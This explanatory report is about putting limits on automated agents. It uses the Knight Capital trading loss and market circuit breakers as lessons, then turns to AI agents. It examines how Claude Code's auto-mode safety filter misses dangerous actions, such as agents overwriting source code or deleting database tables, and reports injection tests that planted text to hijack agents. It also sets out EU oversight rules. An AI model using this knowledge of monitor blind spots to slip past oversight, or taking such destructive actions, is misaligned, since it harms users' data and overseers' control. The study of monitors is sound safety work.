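Financial firms faced this problem before AI agents existed, because their programs trade far faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the events.

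Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before that day, a technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that switched on the old function. That function no longer stopped when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and hadn't retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

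Knight had time to prevent this. The market opened at 9:30 a.m., and from about 8:01 the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. They couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and one attempt removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started sending bad orders too.

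The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The final position was about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If the position had grown at a steady pace, it would have passed $2 million in under a second. If an automatic block had then taken 10 seconds to work, the position would have been about $25 million. Knight lost about 7% of its position's value, and losing the same percentage of $25 million would have cost it less than $2 million.

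### Order limits and trading pauses

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits, have implausible prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. It had applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's staff had listed their existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. They hadn't considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

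The rule is still in force. Knight's losses are good evidence that a connected limit would have helped that firm, but they can't show how many similar accidents the rule has prevented elsewhere.

Exchanges add a second layer by pausing trading for everyone. US exchanges reject trades outside a moving price band for each stock, and pause trading in that stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. They also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the afternoon. If it falls 20%, they close for the day.

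During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, according to the joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator. The halt came in the middle of a steep fall. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. This is only one event, and the buyers might have returned anyway, but the timing makes the pause a likely cause of the recovery.

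Pauses can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused individual stocks and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds whose shares weren't trading. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide pause, which closed the markets early twice before China suspended it within a week. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the pause could lock them in.

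A price-based pause would also have missed much of Knight's faulty trading. The SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves above 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks it traded by mistake. In many of the others, Knight was buying or selling shares it didn't want without moving the price enough to attract attention. An agent's employer likewise needs both a limit on the agent's actions and an alarm for when the wider system looks abnormal.

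### Monitors that act before a person can

An automated monitor can check each action just before it happens. Claude Code's auto-mode filter receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the filter towards a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier commands because they might contain an attacker's instructions. When the filter misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might mistake a request to tidy up a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the change's history.

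A filter that reads only the command can't detect what a program will do when it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's filter allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, the program also overwrote the project's source code, and in the other it deleted three database tables. The paper's alternative first runs the command in an isolated copy and gives the monitor a short report of what changed. The report gives the monitor independent evidence, as an altitude reading would have given the captain of the Vincennes. This method blocked both commands, and in the database case the agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the program it needed. But an isolated copy can't fully show the effects of an email or a payment.

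Test results for monitors depend heavily on the cases that testers choose. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Anthropic's filter missed 81% of dangerous actions in a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, compared with 17% in the company's own test. One reason is that edits to project files bypass the filter.

Outside firms have done some of the checking. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the filter with invented examples, and Anthropic reports that improvements cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents running three Claude models in auto mode by planting text in the material they read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the repeats add little information, the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be about 4%. Anthropic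 commissioned the work and published the results, so a company that relies on the filter should also test it on its own systems.

Reading a sample of the actions the monitor allowed won't reveal much about how often it misses dangerous ones. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 17% of those. A person who carefully read 1,000 allowed actions would have about a 16% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Planting 100 harmless imitations of dangerous commands would give a usable estimate of the miss rate within a day. Someone other than the monitor's builders should choose the imitations, and the agent should have no access to the test or the monitor's settings.

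### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

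The article covers much of what the air-defence investigations found missing. It names automation bias, and it requires that a system can be stopped in a safe state. This is stricter than requiring a stop button, since a database stopped halfway through a move may not be safe. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, it normally requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately. But it sets no minimum time for supervisors to decide and no test of whether they catch mistakes. Its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for an override that supervisors can't use in practice. A regulator could reasonably argue that a system whose supervisors never have time to act isn't under effective oversight.

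Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring or credit decisions, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers would use to comply.

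The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general definition of an AI system covers them, but that the high-risk requirements apply only to some. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. An agent that screens job applicants probably would be. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, AI that manages digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it is meant to be a "safety component", so the cloud agent in the example probably wouldn't be.

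A general-purpose agent is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its developer presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that a developer can't avoid the category by adding a human reviewer either. The guidelines aren't binding. The final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026).

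Many agents that could delete a company's data will therefore fall outside Article 14 even after it applies, so their owners will have to set limits on their own initiative.

### What limits cost

Companies use agents because they are fast, so limits that slow them down could remove much of the benefit. That is a good reason not to have a person approve everything, but a much weaker reason to avoid automatic limits. In *Shall We Approve?*, a typical check took 3.2 seconds, and the checks for a whole task cost about 2 cents. If an agent ran 300 commands, checking them all would add 16 minutes. Claude Code skips the check for reading files and for edits inside the project. If that left 30 commands to check, the delay would be 96 seconds.

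Replacing human approval with automatic checks may speed up the work. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose the mode and may have differed from others to begin with, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. The figure also doesn't show whether the changes were better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

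The bigger drawback of limits is often the work of maintaining them. Someone has to update an agent's permissions whenever its job changes and adjust the settings of an isolated workspace for each new tool. If that work falls behind, the limits block legitimate tasks and staff look for ways round them. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks altogether.

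Speed matters most when an agent is defending a network against a live attack. Even then, the defenders can separate the actions they can undo from those they can't. The agent could disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, because an engineer can reconnect it later, but it should not be able to erase the computer's files.
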